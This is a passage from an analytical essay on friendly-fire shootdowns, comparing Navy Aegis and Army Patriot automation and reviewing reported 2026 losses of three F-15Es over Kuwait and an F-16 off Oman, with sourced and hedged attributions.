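0.3 + 0.7 × 0.5⁵ ≈ 32 per cent.

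The watch team aboard Gettysburg shared the same faulty IFF and the same belief that all the aircraft had landed, so five more sailors would have made little difference. An outside check, such as a call to the carrier asking which jets were still in the air, would have helped more than another console, although TWZ reports that the carrier and the cruiser were giving aircrews conflicting information that night.

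The accident record is not enough to determine which service's approach is safer. Patriot crews in 2003 guarded land under the return routes of a huge air campaign, while Aegis ships often have open sea around them and few friendly aircraft nearby. Gettysburg was defending a carrier that was recovering its jets during an attack, a situation closer to Patriot's in Iraq than to most Aegis operations. That may explain the similar error better than any change in the Navy's attitude to automation.

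### Three F-15Es over Kuwait

A crew can also shoot down friendly aircraft without an automatic firing mode. US Central Command's statement *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026) says that "Kuwaiti air defenses" mistakenly shot down three American F-15E fighters on 2 March 2026, during attacks by Iranian aircraft, missiles and drones. All six airmen ejected safely.

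Early accounts assumed that ground-based missiles had downed the three U.S. F-15Es. The Daily Beast's *Trump Humiliated by Allied Pilot Who Downed $100 Million Worth of U.S. Jets* (2026) relays a Wall Street Journal report that one Kuwaiti pilot, flying an American-made F/A-18, fired three missiles at them. The Journal's sources, who were familiar with the initial incident reports, said Kuwaiti forces were already on edge because an Iranian drone had just got through their defences and killed six American troops. AVweb's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Suspected in Downing of Three U.S. F-15Es* adds that the pilot was responding to drones entering Kuwaiti airspace.

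If the reports are right, a person decided to fire, apparently three times. Central Command gives the time as 11.03 p.m. on the US east coast, which was just after seven in the morning in Kuwait. It was therefore daylight, but there is no published information on whether the pilot was close enough to see his target. He may have had only a radar symbol and no IFF reply. The case therefore shows that removing automatic firing does not prevent misidentification, but it does not show how people perform without automated sensors.

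There are no official findings yet. While it investigated, Central Command declined to say whether a Kuwaiti aircraft was involved. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Aircraft Combat Losses in Operation Epic Fury* (2026), updated on 5 October, lists the three jets as lost to friendly fire and gives no cause. Until an inquiry reports on the pilot's instruments and orders, the attribution of the losses to him rests on unnamed sources.

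The cause of a more recent loss is even less certain. An American F-16 went down off Oman on 4 December 2026, and an American drone boat picked up the pilot. Gordon (2026), in *Friendly Fire Believed Responsible for Downed F-16 Near Iran*, cites people familiar with the initial review who believe that another American fighter hit the jet. Central Command says only that the cause is under investigation, and President Trump has said that the aircraft may have malfunctioned.
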